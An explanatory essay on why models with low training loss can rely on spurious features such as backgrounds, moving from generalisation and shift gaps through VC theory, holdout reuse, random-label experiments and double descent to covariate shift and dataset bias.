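# Why models with low training loss can learn the wrong features, and why held-out data may not show it

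## Training loss, true loss and the two gaps between them

Supervised machine learning fits a model to examples labelled with the right answer. To build software that sorts photographs of animals, for example, a developer collects several thousand photographs, labels each one, and runs an optimisation procedure that adjusts the model until its answers match the labels. The developer already has the answers for these photographs, but hopes that a model that does well on them will also do well on photographs nobody has labelled.

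The hope can fail in two ways. The collection may not represent the source it came from, either because it is too small or just by chance, or the source may differ from the world in which people use the model. The usual safeguard, a test on examples kept out of training, measures only the first kind of failure. A model can therefore have a low training loss and a good test score while its answers depend on something in the pictures that has little to do with the animals.

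*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard example, a thought experiment in which a neural network is trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the training photographs of cows show green pasture, and most of those of camels show desert. The network minimises its training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, so it fails on photographs of cows on a beach.

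Later papers sometimes retell this as a laboratory result. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020), for instance, credits Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) with training a network to tell the two animals apart. Their paper, *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, instead shows three photographs of cows with the tags that a commercial service, Clarifai, returned for them. Clarifai tagged the cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but "cow" was not among its top five tags for either of the two photographs by the sea. Three photographs are weak evidence, but the example is simple enough to work through with exact, though invented, numbers.

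### Loss, risk and the training sample

Suppose each photograph has two yes-or-no cues, shape and background. Shape points to the right animal in 90% of photographs and misleads in the rest because of long grass or a bad angle. Background points to the right animal in 95%. Cows and camels are equally common, and the cues are independent given the label. Among photographs of cows, for example, the background is equally likely to mislead whether or not the shape does. Each cue is a *feature*, a property of the input that a model's output can depend on.

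A *loss* is a number that scores one answer against the truth. The simplest is the 0–1 loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. (Neural networks usually train on smoother losses that also penalise misplaced confidence, but nothing below turns on the difference.)

The *source distribution*, P, is the probability distribution that the developer's examples come from. In this example, it consists of photographs on the web, with cows on grass and camels on sand. The *target distribution*, Q, is the distribution of cases that people want the model to work on, such as photographs that herders take with their phones. The *risk* of a model f is its expected loss over a stated distribution, written R_P(f) for P and R_Q(f) for Q. With the 0–1 loss, risk is the probability of an error. The rule "follow the background" has a risk of 5% on P, compared with 10% for "follow the shape".

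In a real problem nobody can compute R_P, because nobody has P. The developer has a sample S of n labelled examples, and the average loss over them is the *empirical risk*, the quantity that people usually mean by training loss:

R_S(f) = (1/n) · Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

*Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) means choosing the model for which this average is lowest. Vapnik's 1991 conference paper, *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, presents ERM as minimising the empirical risk in place of the risk itself, which is unknown. The justification depends on the examples being *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.), which means that each one is drawn separately from the same fixed distribution. A thousand photographs picked at random from the web satisfy this assumption, but a thousand frames from one film of one cow do not.

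On 1,000 training photographs the background rule might get 46 wrong and the shape rule 103. ERM returns the background rule.

### The identity

How far can the error in use lie from the error in training? Adding and subtracting R_P(f) splits the distance in two:

R_Q(f) − R_S(f) = [R_P(f) − R_S(f)] + [R_Q(f) − R_P(f)]

This identity holds for every model and every pair of distributions. The first bracket is the *generalisation gap*, which is how much worse the model does on the source distribution as a whole than on its training examples. The second bracket is how much worse the model does on the target than on the source. It has no settled name, so we call it the *shift gap*. Either gap can be negative. For example, the shift gap is negative when the model does better on the target because it is easier than the source.

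The background rule makes 46 errors on the training photographs, a rate of 4.6%. Its error rate is 5% on the source and 50% on a target where cows and camels stand on grass and sand equally often. The difference of 45.4 points between training and target error is the sum of a generalisation gap of 0.4 points and a shift gap of 45 points.

Terminology varies between papers. *Learning under Distribution Mismatch and Model Misspecification* (2021) calls the whole left-hand side the "generalization gap". *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses "generalization error" for the model's loss on the target minus the lowest loss any model in the class could reach there.

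The two brackets respond very differently to more data. The first shrinks as the sample grows, under conditions that statisticians have worked out since 1971. The second compares two distributions, and a larger sample from P changes neither. For the model that ERM returns, Li and colleagues prove an upper bound on the excess loss on the target that makes the division visible. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess is no more than

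L · W(P, Q) + [J_P − J_Q] + (a term that falls as 1/√n)

W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that the probability mass of P must move to turn P into Q. L limits how fast the loss can change with the input, and J_P and J_Q are the lowest risks attainable on source and target. The sample size n appears only in the last term. The proof assumes that the data and the loss are bounded.

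An upper bound may be far too pessimistic, so the paper also gives an example in which the shift does increase the loss. Every data point z equals 1, the model chooses a number x between 0 and 1, and the loss is |1 − xz|. ERM chooses x = 1, which gives zero loss. If every point in the target distribution is instead 1 + s, the loss at x = 1 becomes s, the distance the data moved, although x = 1/(1 + s) would give zero loss. A larger sample would not help, because none of this loss comes from sampling error.

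In the cow and camel example, a larger sample makes ERM more likely to return the wrong rule. The background rule has lower risk on P than the shape rule, but with only 20 training photographs, the shape rule has the lower training loss by chance about one time in six. With 1,000 photographs, this almost never happens.

### What a held-out set measures

A *held-out set* contains examples from the source that the developer keeps out of training. The average loss on it estimates R_P(f). *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions for that estimate to be sound: the evaluation data must be independent of the models under test, the examples must be i.i.d. draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them. When these conditions hold, the score is a valid measure of expected error on that distribution. Any wider claim needs further assumptions.

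Independence is the hardest condition to meet in practice, because people tune their models on the same test set again and again. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, call the resulting inflation of the score the adaptivity gap, and distinguish it from the "distribution gap" between an old and a new source of test images. A large enough test set is easier to get. Recht and colleagues calculate that 10,000 test images are enough to estimate accuracy to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, and the margin narrows as accuracy rises. At an error of 5% it is 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 10,000), or about 0.4 points.

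So on a held-out set of 10,000 photographs, the background rule has a measured error of 5%, give or take 0.4 points, and the shape rule 10%, give or take 0.6. The background rule really is more accurate on P, and no combination of the two cues would do better. In a typical 10,000 photographs, both cues are right in 8,550, both are wrong in 50, only background is right in 950, and only shape is right in 450. When the cues disagree, background is right about twice as often as shape, so the best way to combine them is to follow background every time, which is the same as using the background rule alone.

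A third rule, included for comparison, is a lookup table that stores every training photograph with its label and picks one of the two labels at random for any new photograph. The table below gives the error of each rule, with two possible targets: one where the background carries no information about the animal, and one where the correlation is reversed, so the background suggests the wrong animal 95% of the time.

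| Rule | Training sample | Source P | Target, background uninformative | Target, correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Follow the background | about 5% | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| Follow the shape | about 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The lookup table has the lowest training loss of the three, but its whole failure lies in the generalisation gap, so it shows up in the held-out loss. The background rule's failure lies entirely in the shift gap, which contains R_Q. A held-out set from P can't measure this gap because it has no photographs from Q, and enlarging the set to a million would only make the 5% estimate more precise.

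The background is right in 95% of the source's photographs. If that share falls below 90% in the target, the background rule becomes less accurate than the shape rule, so a modest shift is enough to change the ranking.

Shape is the safer rule because its error stays at 10% across all three distributions, while the background rule's error reaches 95%. Shape is not the best rule on every target, though. Where the correlation is reversed, a rule that reads the background and gives the opposite answer errs only 5% of the time, but nobody could know to use it without knowing Q. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) bases its definitions on worst-case error. Invariant features are those used by the classifier with the lowest worst-case error over a class of distributions, and all other features are spurious.

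An *intended feature* is a property that people want the model to use and that stays predictive on the target. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that works on the source and fails on the target, and the property it relies on is a spurious feature. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that does well on i.i.d. test data but fails an *out-of-distribution* (OOD) test, whose examples come from a distribution other than the source. Both definitions depend on which cases matter. The background rule works for a farmer whose cows are always on pasture and whose camels are always on sand.

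Researchers often write that a model "exploits" a shortcut, and Arjovsky and colleagues call the landscape rule a "cheat". Here, such words mean that the optimisation returned a rule whose output depends on the background, because that rule had the lower average loss. They don't imply that the model intended anything or understood that one cue was permitted and the other forbidden.

Beery and colleagues measured a shift gap in real photographs of wild animals in the American Southwest. The pictures came from 20 automatic cameras, each fixed in one place, and they trained a network on ten of the locations. The network named the wrong animal in 19.06% of pictures taken at those locations on other days. The error rose to 41.04% at nine new locations in the same region with the same species, a shift gap of 22 points. The overall mix of species was similar in the two tests, so they doubt that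 it explains the gap. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error at new locations was still more than double the error at familiar ones. Cropping removes most of the scenery but keeps the lighting and the type of camera, so the scenery is probably not the whole explanation.

How the developer splits the data affects what held-out data can show. Beery and colleagues alternated training and test days because a single cut-off date had introduced changes of season and vegetation as an extra difficulty. Arjovsky and colleagues see a drawback in the usual practice of shuffling data. For example, the makers of MNIST, a widely used set of handwritten digits, mixed the writers so that the training and test sets would resemble each other. This makes the i.i.d. assumption more accurate, but it discards the record of what changes from one writer to the next,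 which could help distinguish a stable feature from a spurious one.

### When both cues are perfect

In the example so far, ERM selects a model that uses the background because, on P, the background predicts the label better than shape does. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that this explanation applies only when the intended feature, here shape, does not fully predict the label.

Suppose both cues are right in every photograph from P. Cows always look like cows and stand on grass, and camels always look like camels and stand on sand. The shape rule and the background rule then give the same answer for every photograph P can produce. Both have zero training loss and make no errors on a held-out set from P, however large.

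Two other rules tie with them. Two yes-or-no cues can combine in four ways, and the source contains only the two combinations in which they agree. It therefore doesn't determine how a model should classify a cow on sand or a camel on grass, so four rules fit it equally well: follow the shape, follow the background, answer "cow" if either cue points to a cow, or answer "cow" only if both do. On a target where the background is uninformative and shape is still perfect, the shape rule has 0% error, the background rule 50%, and the other two 25% each. If the background correlation is reversed, the shape rule still has 0% error, but the background rule has 100% and the other two 50% each.

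When two cues agree in almost every photograph, held-out data may still not show which one the model learned. If the cues disagree in one photograph out of 100,000, a held-out set of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no photograph where they disagree.

Geirhos and colleagues built a small example of this. They trained a fully connected network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons always in the other two corners. The network could solve the task by shape, by location or by counting white pixels, because the moons were smaller. All three rules worked equally well on test pictures with the same layout, so those pictures could not show which rule the network had learned. When the researchers moved the objects to other corners, accuracy fell to the level of guessing, which showed that the network had learned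 location. Nothing in the training pictures favoured location over shape, so the preference must have come from the network's design and its training procedure. A convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it applies the same filters at every position in the image.

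## 1971 to 2019: When a low training loss can be trusted

Developers need a held-out set because they cannot always trust the training loss. In the 1960s, statisticians began to work out when a low training loss can be trusted. Their answer depends more on how many rules training could have returned than on which one it did return.

### Fixed rules and chosen rules

If a developer writes down a rule f before collecting any photographs, each photograph in the sample is like a toss of a biased coin that lands on "error" with probability R_P(f). By the law of large numbers, the share of errors approaches R_P(f) as the sample grows, so the training loss is a fair estimate of the risk.

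The estimate stops being fair when the developer chooses the rule because it fits the sample. If a million rules each sort animals by independent coin flips, every one has a risk of 50%. On a sample of 20 photographs, any given rule has about a one in a million chance (1 in 2²⁰) of getting all 20 right, but there is about a 61% chance that at least one of the million will. If one does, ERM returns a rule with a training loss of zero and a risk of 50%. The law of large numbers holds for each rule taken alone, but ERM searches all of them and returns the one with the lowest training loss, which here is the one whose risk the sample underestimates most.

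Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sample can mislead about one fixed rule. For a loss between 0 and 1 and n i.i.d. examples,

Pr( |R_S(f) − R_P(f)| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²)

Now let H be the set of rules that training could return, and |H| the number of rules in it. The chance that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, a fact known as the *union bound*. So the chance that the sample misleads by t or more about any rule in H is at most 2|H| · exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ, the failure probability that the developer will tolerate, and solving for t gives

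t = √( ln(2|H|/δ) / (2n) )

With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in H has a training loss within t of its risk. Because this holds for all the rules at once, it also holds for whichever one ERM picks.

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, t is 0.014 for one fixed rule and 0.030 for the best of a million. For the best of a trillion it is still only 0.040, because the number of rules enters through its logarithm. (The 1.4 points for a single rule are wider than the 0.4 points calculated earlier for a rule with a 5% error, because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold whatever the error rate is.)

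The bound also limits how much worse ERM's choice can be than the best rule in H. The chosen rule's risk is at most t above its training loss. That training loss is no higher than the best rule's, which is at most t above the best rule's risk. The chosen rule's risk is therefore at most 2t above the best rule's, or about 6 points with a million rules.

The guarantee is useless when H is very large. For example, there are 2^N lookup tables that assign "cow" or "camel" to each of N possible photographs. If H contains all of them, t would be about 0.59 even with a sample as large as N, while guessing gives an error of only 50%.

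### Infinitely many rules

Most useful classes of rules are infinite, so the union bound is infinite for them. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses the example of a shopper who judges mangoes by colour and softness. Each mango is a point on a chart, and each rule is one of infinitely many straight lines that could separate the mangoes judged good from the rest.

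Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, solved this problem. They begin by noting that Bernoulli's theorem concerns the frequency of a single event, while some applications must use one sample for a whole class of events. They wanted conditions for *uniform convergence*, which means that the largest gap between frequency and probability anywhere in the class shrinks to zero as the sample grows. They had drafted the results by July 1966 and announced them in 1968, three years before the proofs appeared.

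Their proof replaces the number of rules with the number of label patterns. Two lines that put the same mangoes on the same sides have the same training loss, so the sample can't tell them apart. They may still differ on other mangoes, so the proof imagines a second sample of n examples from the same source. If a rule's training loss is far from its risk, it will probably be far from its loss on the second sample too. That comparison involves only 2n points, and on 2n points even an infinite class can produce only finitely many patterns. Georgia Tech's *A second look at the theory of generalization*, a set of lecture notes, calls the largest possible number of patterns the growth function, m_H(2n). In its standard form, the inequality is

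Pr( largest gap in H > t ) ≤ 4 · m_H(2n) · exp(−nt²/8)

Straight lines can split three points in all eight possible ways, provided the points are not in a row. They can split four points in at most 14 of the 16 possible ways. The *VC dimension* of a class, named after the two mathematicians, is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For lines on a chart it is 3. Beyond the VC dimension, the number of labellings the class can produce grows only as a power of the number of points, while the number of possible labellings doubles with each new point. Lines can split k points in at most k² − k + 2 ways, which is about 400 million for 20,000 points. Putting this into the inequality with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 gives t = 0.14. With a million mangoes, t falls to 0.016.

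A class has uniform convergence under every possible distribution exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The number of adjustable parameters is not a reliable substitute for VC dimension. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that the curves sin(αx) have one parameter, α, but an infinite VC dimension.

The guarantee holds for a class of rules regardless of what the individual rules are like. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that a small class of complicated rules gets the same guarantee as a small class of simple ones. The features the rules use do not matter either, so the training loss would be just as trustworthy for an equally small class that contained only rules about the background of a photograph.

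A small class has a cost, because it may not contain any good rule. The shopper's best straight line may still misjudge many mangoes, while a curve would do better. Vapnik's answer was *structural risk minimisation*. The developer arranges k classes in order of increasing capacity (lines, then quadratic curves, and so on) and chooses the rule for which this sum is lowest:

R_S(f) + tᵢ(n, δ/k)

Here tᵢ is the bound for the first class that contains the rule, and dividing δ by k accounts for looking at several classes. With 10,000 mangoes, tᵢ is about 0.14 for lines and 0.20 for quadratic curves, so the method picks a curve over a line only if the curve lowers the training error by more than six percentage points.

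Structural risk minimisation favours small classes because their training losses are more reliable, not because it assumes that the world is simple. Few developers calculate its penalties, which are too pessimistic to be useful. The theory served mainly to justify *regularisation*, the practice of adding a penalty or restriction to training to discourage complicated solutions.

### Held-out sets and their reuse

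Testing on held-out data avoids the problem of capacity. If a developer trains one model and then tests it on 10,000 fresh examples, there is only one candidate at the time of the test, so Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 1.4 points whether the model is a straight line or a network with a billion parameters. If the developer trains 100 models and reports the best held-out score, the union bound raises the margin to 2.0 points.

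This calculation requires the developer to settle on all 100 models before seeing any held-out result. In practice, people look at a score, adjust the model and test again. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how misleading held-out scores can then become. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

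Their simulated analyst followed a common procedure:

1. Measure how strongly each attribute correlates with the label, on both the training set and the held-out set.
2. Keep the attributes whose two correlations have the same sign and are both above a threshold.
3. Take the 500 of these with the strongest training correlations and let them vote on the label.

The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the training set and over 63% on the held-out set, but about 50% on fresh data.

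If the analyst had compared 10,001 classifiers fixed in advance, the union bound would have allowed an error of only 2.5 points, far less than the 13 that occurred. But the analyst used the held-out set to help choose the final vote from roughly 10^1,000 possible signed choices of 500 attributes. For a class that large, the bound is about 34 points. Each chosen attribute correlated slightly with the held-out labels by chance, and the vote added up all 500 of these chance correlations.

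Dwork and colleagues propose a remedy called Thresholdout, which controls the analyst's access to the held-out set. When the analyst submits a model, the algorithm compares its average scores on the training and held-out sets. If the scores are close, the algorithm returns the training score, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the held-out examples. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, it returns no more scores. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as few of them overfit. In the experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%. The analyst could still find a good classifier in a second dataset, where 20 of the attributes did carry a weak signal. The experiment used a looser version than the proof requires,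 with different noise and smaller safety margins.

How much reuse inflates real benchmark scores is an empirical matter, which the rebuilt ImageNet test set later helped to settle.

### No free lunch

Uniform convergence keeps the training loss close to the risk, but both can be high. In the 1990s, David Wolpert published the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which concern whether any method can guarantee a low risk without assumptions about the problem. In the best-known version, every learning algorithm has the same expected error on inputs outside the training set when the error is averaged equally over all possible ways of labelling the inputs.

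To see why, suppose the training set contains every possible input except three. There are eight ways to label those three, and any set of guesses gets 1.5 right on average across the eight. An algorithm that returned the rule with the *highest* training loss would therefore do just as well as ERM on those inputs. Wolpert explains in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that he leaves the training inputs out of the score because otherwise an algorithm would get credit merely for reproducing their labels.

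The theorem implies that every successful learning algorithm depends on an *inductive bias*, a tendency to favour some rules over others that fit the same data. It does not imply that all algorithms are equally good on real problems, because the average gives the same weight to every labelling, and almost all labellings look like noise, unlike the labels people give to photographs of animals.

The theorem also doesn't conflict with Vapnik and Chervonenkis. If the labels were noise, the best straight line through a large sample would have a training error and a risk both near 50%. The gap between them would be small, as the inequality requires, and the developer would see from the training loss that the line had failed. Sterkenburg and colleagues write that the classical theory guarantees a nearly best rule from whatever class the developer supplies. The developer still has to supply a class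 that contains a good rule.

### Networks that fit random labels

Modern neural networks have so many *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, that a bound based on the size of the class is no help. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) describes training a network with 1,649,402 weights. If a computer stores each weight in 32 bits, the network can express at most 2 to the power of 53 million different rules. For 50,000 training examples, the union bound guarantees only that the generalisation gap is below about 19, or 1,900 percentage points, when the gap can't exceed 100 points anyway.

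A tighter bound might still have been possible if training could reach only a small part of this enormous class. That smaller class could then have explained why networks did well on held-out data. Zhang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR10, a set of small colour images in ten categories, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same networks with the same settings.

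The networks learned the random labels almost perfectly. Training took only slightly longer, although the researchers had expected it to stall or slow down a great deal. The table gives the accuracies of networks trained without regularisation. Inception and AlexNet are small versions of two well-known image networks, and the others are plain fully connected networks.

| Network | Weights | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
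|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

The networks could also fit images whose pixels were pure noise. When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network learned 95.20% of the random labels and scored 0.11% on the test set.

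If a bound on the gap between training and test error depends only on the class of rules and the number of examples, it must be the same for true and random labels. Inception's gap on random labels is 90 points, so any such bound must be at least 90 points. That makes it useless for the true labels, where the gap is 14 points.

Zhang and colleagues apply this reasoning to other classical measures. *Rademacher complexity* measures how well a class of models can fit random labels on a given set of inputs. The experiment comes close to measuring this directly, and its result means the complexity must be near its maximum. *Uniform stability* measures how much the trained model can change when one example is replaced. It ignores the labels, so it can't distinguish the two cases either.

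Inception scored well on test data even without regularisation. Random cropping of the images and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, raised its CIFAR10 accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%. On ImageNet, the full set of regularisers raised accuracy more, from 59.80% to 77.84%, but 59.80% is still far above the 0.1% that guessing would give.

They also prove that a network with two layers and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples with d input numbers each, so a network doesn't need to be especially large to memorise a sample. The construction projects the examples onto a line, where they fall at n different points. It then gives each example a unit that switches on just before its point and stays on for every point to the right. Setting the units' output weights from left to right fits each example's label without changing the labels already set. For CIFAR10 this takes about 103,000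 weights, a sixteenth of what Inception had.

For these networks, zero training loss is not evidence of low risk. The same network reached it on images with true labels and on images with meaningless ones, but its test error was much higher with the meaningless labels.

### Perfect fit and good predictions

Classical theory predicts a U-shaped curve. As the capacity of a model class increases, test error falls while the class gains better rules, then rises as training begins to fit noise. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues found that test error can fall again after this rise, sometimes below its earlier minimum. The second fall begins at the *interpolation threshold*, the point where the class is just large enough to fit the training data perfectly. Belkin and colleagues named this pattern *double descent*. Sterkenburg and colleagues report that the result covered neural networks, decision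 trees and ensembles of models.

The usual explanation is that larger classes offer more ways to fit the data. At the threshold, a class has barely enough freedom to fit every example, including the noise, so the fit may have to be erratic. A larger class contains the same fits and may also contain a smoother one, which training could find.

Zhang and colleagues had already shown how training makes such a choice in a linear model with more weights than examples, where infinitely many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the weights only by adding multiples of the training inputs. If the weights start at zero, it can reach only one of the perfect fits, the one with the smallest *norm* (the length of the weight vector). The training method therefore favors small weights even without an added penalty on large ones.

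But a small norm is not enough to explain good predictions. Zhang and colleagues found that the minimum-norm fit to MNIST's handwritten digits had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. Preprocessing the images raised the norm to 390 and halved the error.

The double-descent curve is also open to dispute. Alicia Curth and colleagues argued in 2023 that for several of the methods, the second descent disappears and the results follow the classical U-shaped curve if one measures capacity by the effective number of parameters. Their argument does not cover deep networks.

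A model can fit noisy training data perfectly and still have a risk close to the best possible, which Peter Bartlett and colleagues called *benign overfitting* in 2020. Suppose 10% of labels are unpredictable, so the best possible rule has a risk of 10%. A model with zero training loss then has a generalisation gap of at least 10 points, however many examples there are. A bound on this gap that shrinks to zero as the sample grows can't hold for such a model.

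Their analysis of linear regression shows how this can happen. The fitted function is the sum of a simple part, which makes the useful predictions, and a "spiky" part, which absorbs the noise in the training labels. With enough dimensions, the spikes have almost no effect except at the training points. The result depends on the data having the right structure, and in many settings fitting noise still harms predictions.

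### Bounds that get worse with more data

After the random-label experiments, many theorists tried to derive bounds from the weights that training actually produces. Such a bound might use the distance the weights moved from their random starting point, which could be small even in a very large network. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested how several of these bounds change with the number of training examples. They trained a five-layer network on MNIST, updating the weights after each example. Ten times as much data reduced the test error to about 37% of its previous value but raised the bounds almost fivefold, because the weights moved further. This problem was less severe when each update used a larger batch of examples.

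They then constructed a case where no bound of this type can succeed, however clever. The first part of each input carries the label, which is +1 or −1. The second part is D random numbers that carry no information, where D is much larger than the number of examples n. The model's weights start at zero, and training adds to them each training input multiplied by its label. To classify a new input, the model multiplies each number in it by the corresponding weight and outputs the sign of the sum.

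The informative part always contributes 4 points towards the right answer. On a new input, the random part contributes a number that averages zero and is typically about 1 in size if D is a thousand times n, so the model makes fewer than one error in 10,000 new inputs. On a training input, the random part contributes about 32 points towards the right answer, because the weights contain a copy of that input. Reversing the sign of every random part in the training set changes this contribution to about −32 and the total to about −28, so the model gets every example wrong.

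The reversed training set is as probable as the original because the random numbers are symmetric around zero. Uniform convergence requires every model that training might return to have an accurate loss on every sample, except for an excluded group of samples with total probability δ. Any group that contains every reversed set would also contain too many ordinary ones. Even if we consider only the models that training actually returns, all of which have a risk below some tiny ε, no uniform convergence bound can be below 1 − ε.

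Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained network. The network had to classify points by which of two spheres they lay on, in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. Test error fell as the training set grew, but when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified every moved point. They conjecture that deep networks in general have decision boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have many tiny irregularities near the training points.

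These results don't contradict the 1971 theorem. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) notes that uniform convergence can be necessary for learning under every distribution and still fail to explain why a particular algorithm does well on a particular distribution. Nagarajan and Kolter also note that their proof applies only to bounds that limit the gap in both directions, and they leave open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularisation.

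### The theory in 2026

There is still no agreed replacement. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) treats the field as several partly overlapping research programmes.

One popular explanation is that, among the models that fit the data perfectly, training tends to find simple ones. In 2025 Andrew Wilson proposed that networks tend towards functions with low Kolmogorov complexity, roughly those that a short computer program can produce. He argued that the puzzling results can be reproduced with just a flexible model class and a training objective that rewards both a good fit and simplicity.

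Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this uses "simplicity" in a new sense, as a property of a single model. In the classical theory, simplicity is a property of a class of models, and a theorem connects it to the generalisation gap. They know of no comparable theorem for single models. The simplicity of a single model also depends on the language used to describe it, since a function with a short description in one programming language may have a long one in another.

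Bounds based on compression come closest to such a theorem. If a trained network can be compressed into a short description, the union bound has to cover far fewer candidates, and for some networks the resulting bound on error is below 100%. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that these bounds are tight only when the models that fit the data happen to be compressible in the chosen language, which is itself an assumption about the problem. This seems right as an objection to the explanation, but the bounds remain valid. A developer who fixes the language in advance and gets a short description has a valid guarantee, even if the network was compressible by luck.

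The dispute has little effect on everyday practice, because a developer with enough fresh examples can measure R_P directly without a theory of why it is low.

But all of these results assume that future cases come from P. In Hoeffding's inequality, the sample average approaches R_P(f) only because each example is drawn from P. Vapnik and Chervonenkis's imaginary second sample also comes from P, as do the held-out examples that Thresholdout protects. Sterkenburg and colleagues call the i.i.d. assumption substantial, but set that concern aside because the puzzle about deep networks arises even when the assumption holds. None of these bounds contains the target distribution Q, so none limits the shift gap.

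## From 2000: Biased datasets and shifted distributions

Any theory of the shift gap must assume something about how the target differs from the source. The simplest assumption is that the mix of inputs changes, while the right answer for any given input stays the same. Researchers call this *covariate shift* (a covariate is an input variable). The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira analysed it in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000).

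### Covariate shift and importance weighting

The input x occurs with probability p(x) in the source and q(x) in the target. Under covariate shift, p and q differ, but the probability of each label given x is the same in both.

Suppose that 10% of the animal photographs on the web (the source) are night shots, compared with half of the herders' photographs (the target), and that the two sets are otherwise alike. Rule A is wrong on 2% of day shots and 30% of night shots, and rule B is wrong on 8% and 12%. On the source, A's risk is 4.8% and B's is 8.4%, so ERM selects A if there is enough data. On the target, A's risk is 16% and B's is 10%.

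*Importance weighting* corrects the choice by multiplying the loss on each source example by w(x) = q(x)/p(x). If ℓ(x) is a rule's expected loss on input x, then

R_Q(f) = Σ q(x) · ℓ(x) = Σ p(x) · w(x) · ℓ(x)

The last expression is an average over the source, so the developer can estimate it from source examples. A night shot gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and a day shot gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Rule A's weighted error is then 0.9 × 0.56 × 2% + 0.1 × 5 × 30% = 16%, which is its risk on the target. Applying the same weights to held-out source examples gives an estimate of R_Q instead of R_P. The developer can work out the weights from unlabelled target photographs, given enough of them.

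Weighting makes the estimate less precise because a few heavily weighted examples largely determine it. Here, a weighted sample of 1,000 photographs gives an estimate about as precise as 360 unweighted ones would, by the usual formula, (Σw)²/Σw². If only 1% of the source were night shots, the equivalent number would be about 40. If the source had no night shots, their weight would require dividing by zero. The day shots would represent only half of the target, so rule A's weighted error would come out at 1% instead of 16%.

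Some models don't need the correction. Tian (2024), in lecture notes that credit the analysis to Shimodaira, considers a class of models that includes one giving the true probability of each label for each input. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. The true probabilities have the lowest expected loss at every input, so the same model is best for every mix of inputs. The mix matters when the class contains no such model, because reducing errors on some inputs then means making more errors on others.

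Importance weighting fails in both versions of the cow and camel example. In the first, both cues are sometimes wrong. Among photographs where the shape suggests a cow but the background is sand, about 32% show cows on the source, compared with 90% on a target where the background is uninformative. The relation between inputs and labels has changed, which researchers often call *concept shift*, and no weight based on the input alone can correct for it. The developer would need labels from the target. In the version where both cues are perfect, that relation can stay the same, but the source has no photographs of cows on sand to weight.

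Even when the assumption holds, the weights are hard to estimate for whole photographs, since hardly any two are identical. A common method is to train a classifier to tell source photographs from target photographs. If it is trained on equal numbers of both and gives photograph x a probability c(x) of coming from the target, the weight for x is c(x)/(1 − c(x)). If the correct probabilities are all 0 or 1, the two collections do not overlap and weighting cannot help.

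### Guessing the dataset

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained a similar classifier for a different purpose, to test whether the image datasets of the time represented the same visual world, as most of them aimed to. They trained a simple linear classifier on 1,000 images from each of 12 datasets to name the dataset an image came from. It was right on 39% of new images, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training data.

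Classifiers could tell the datasets apart partly because some contained street scenes and others single objects. But when Torralba and Efros cropped the images to show only cars, a classifier could still tell five datasets apart with 61% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. The cars themselves differed between datasets. Caltech-101 favoured side views, and ImageNet had many racing cars.

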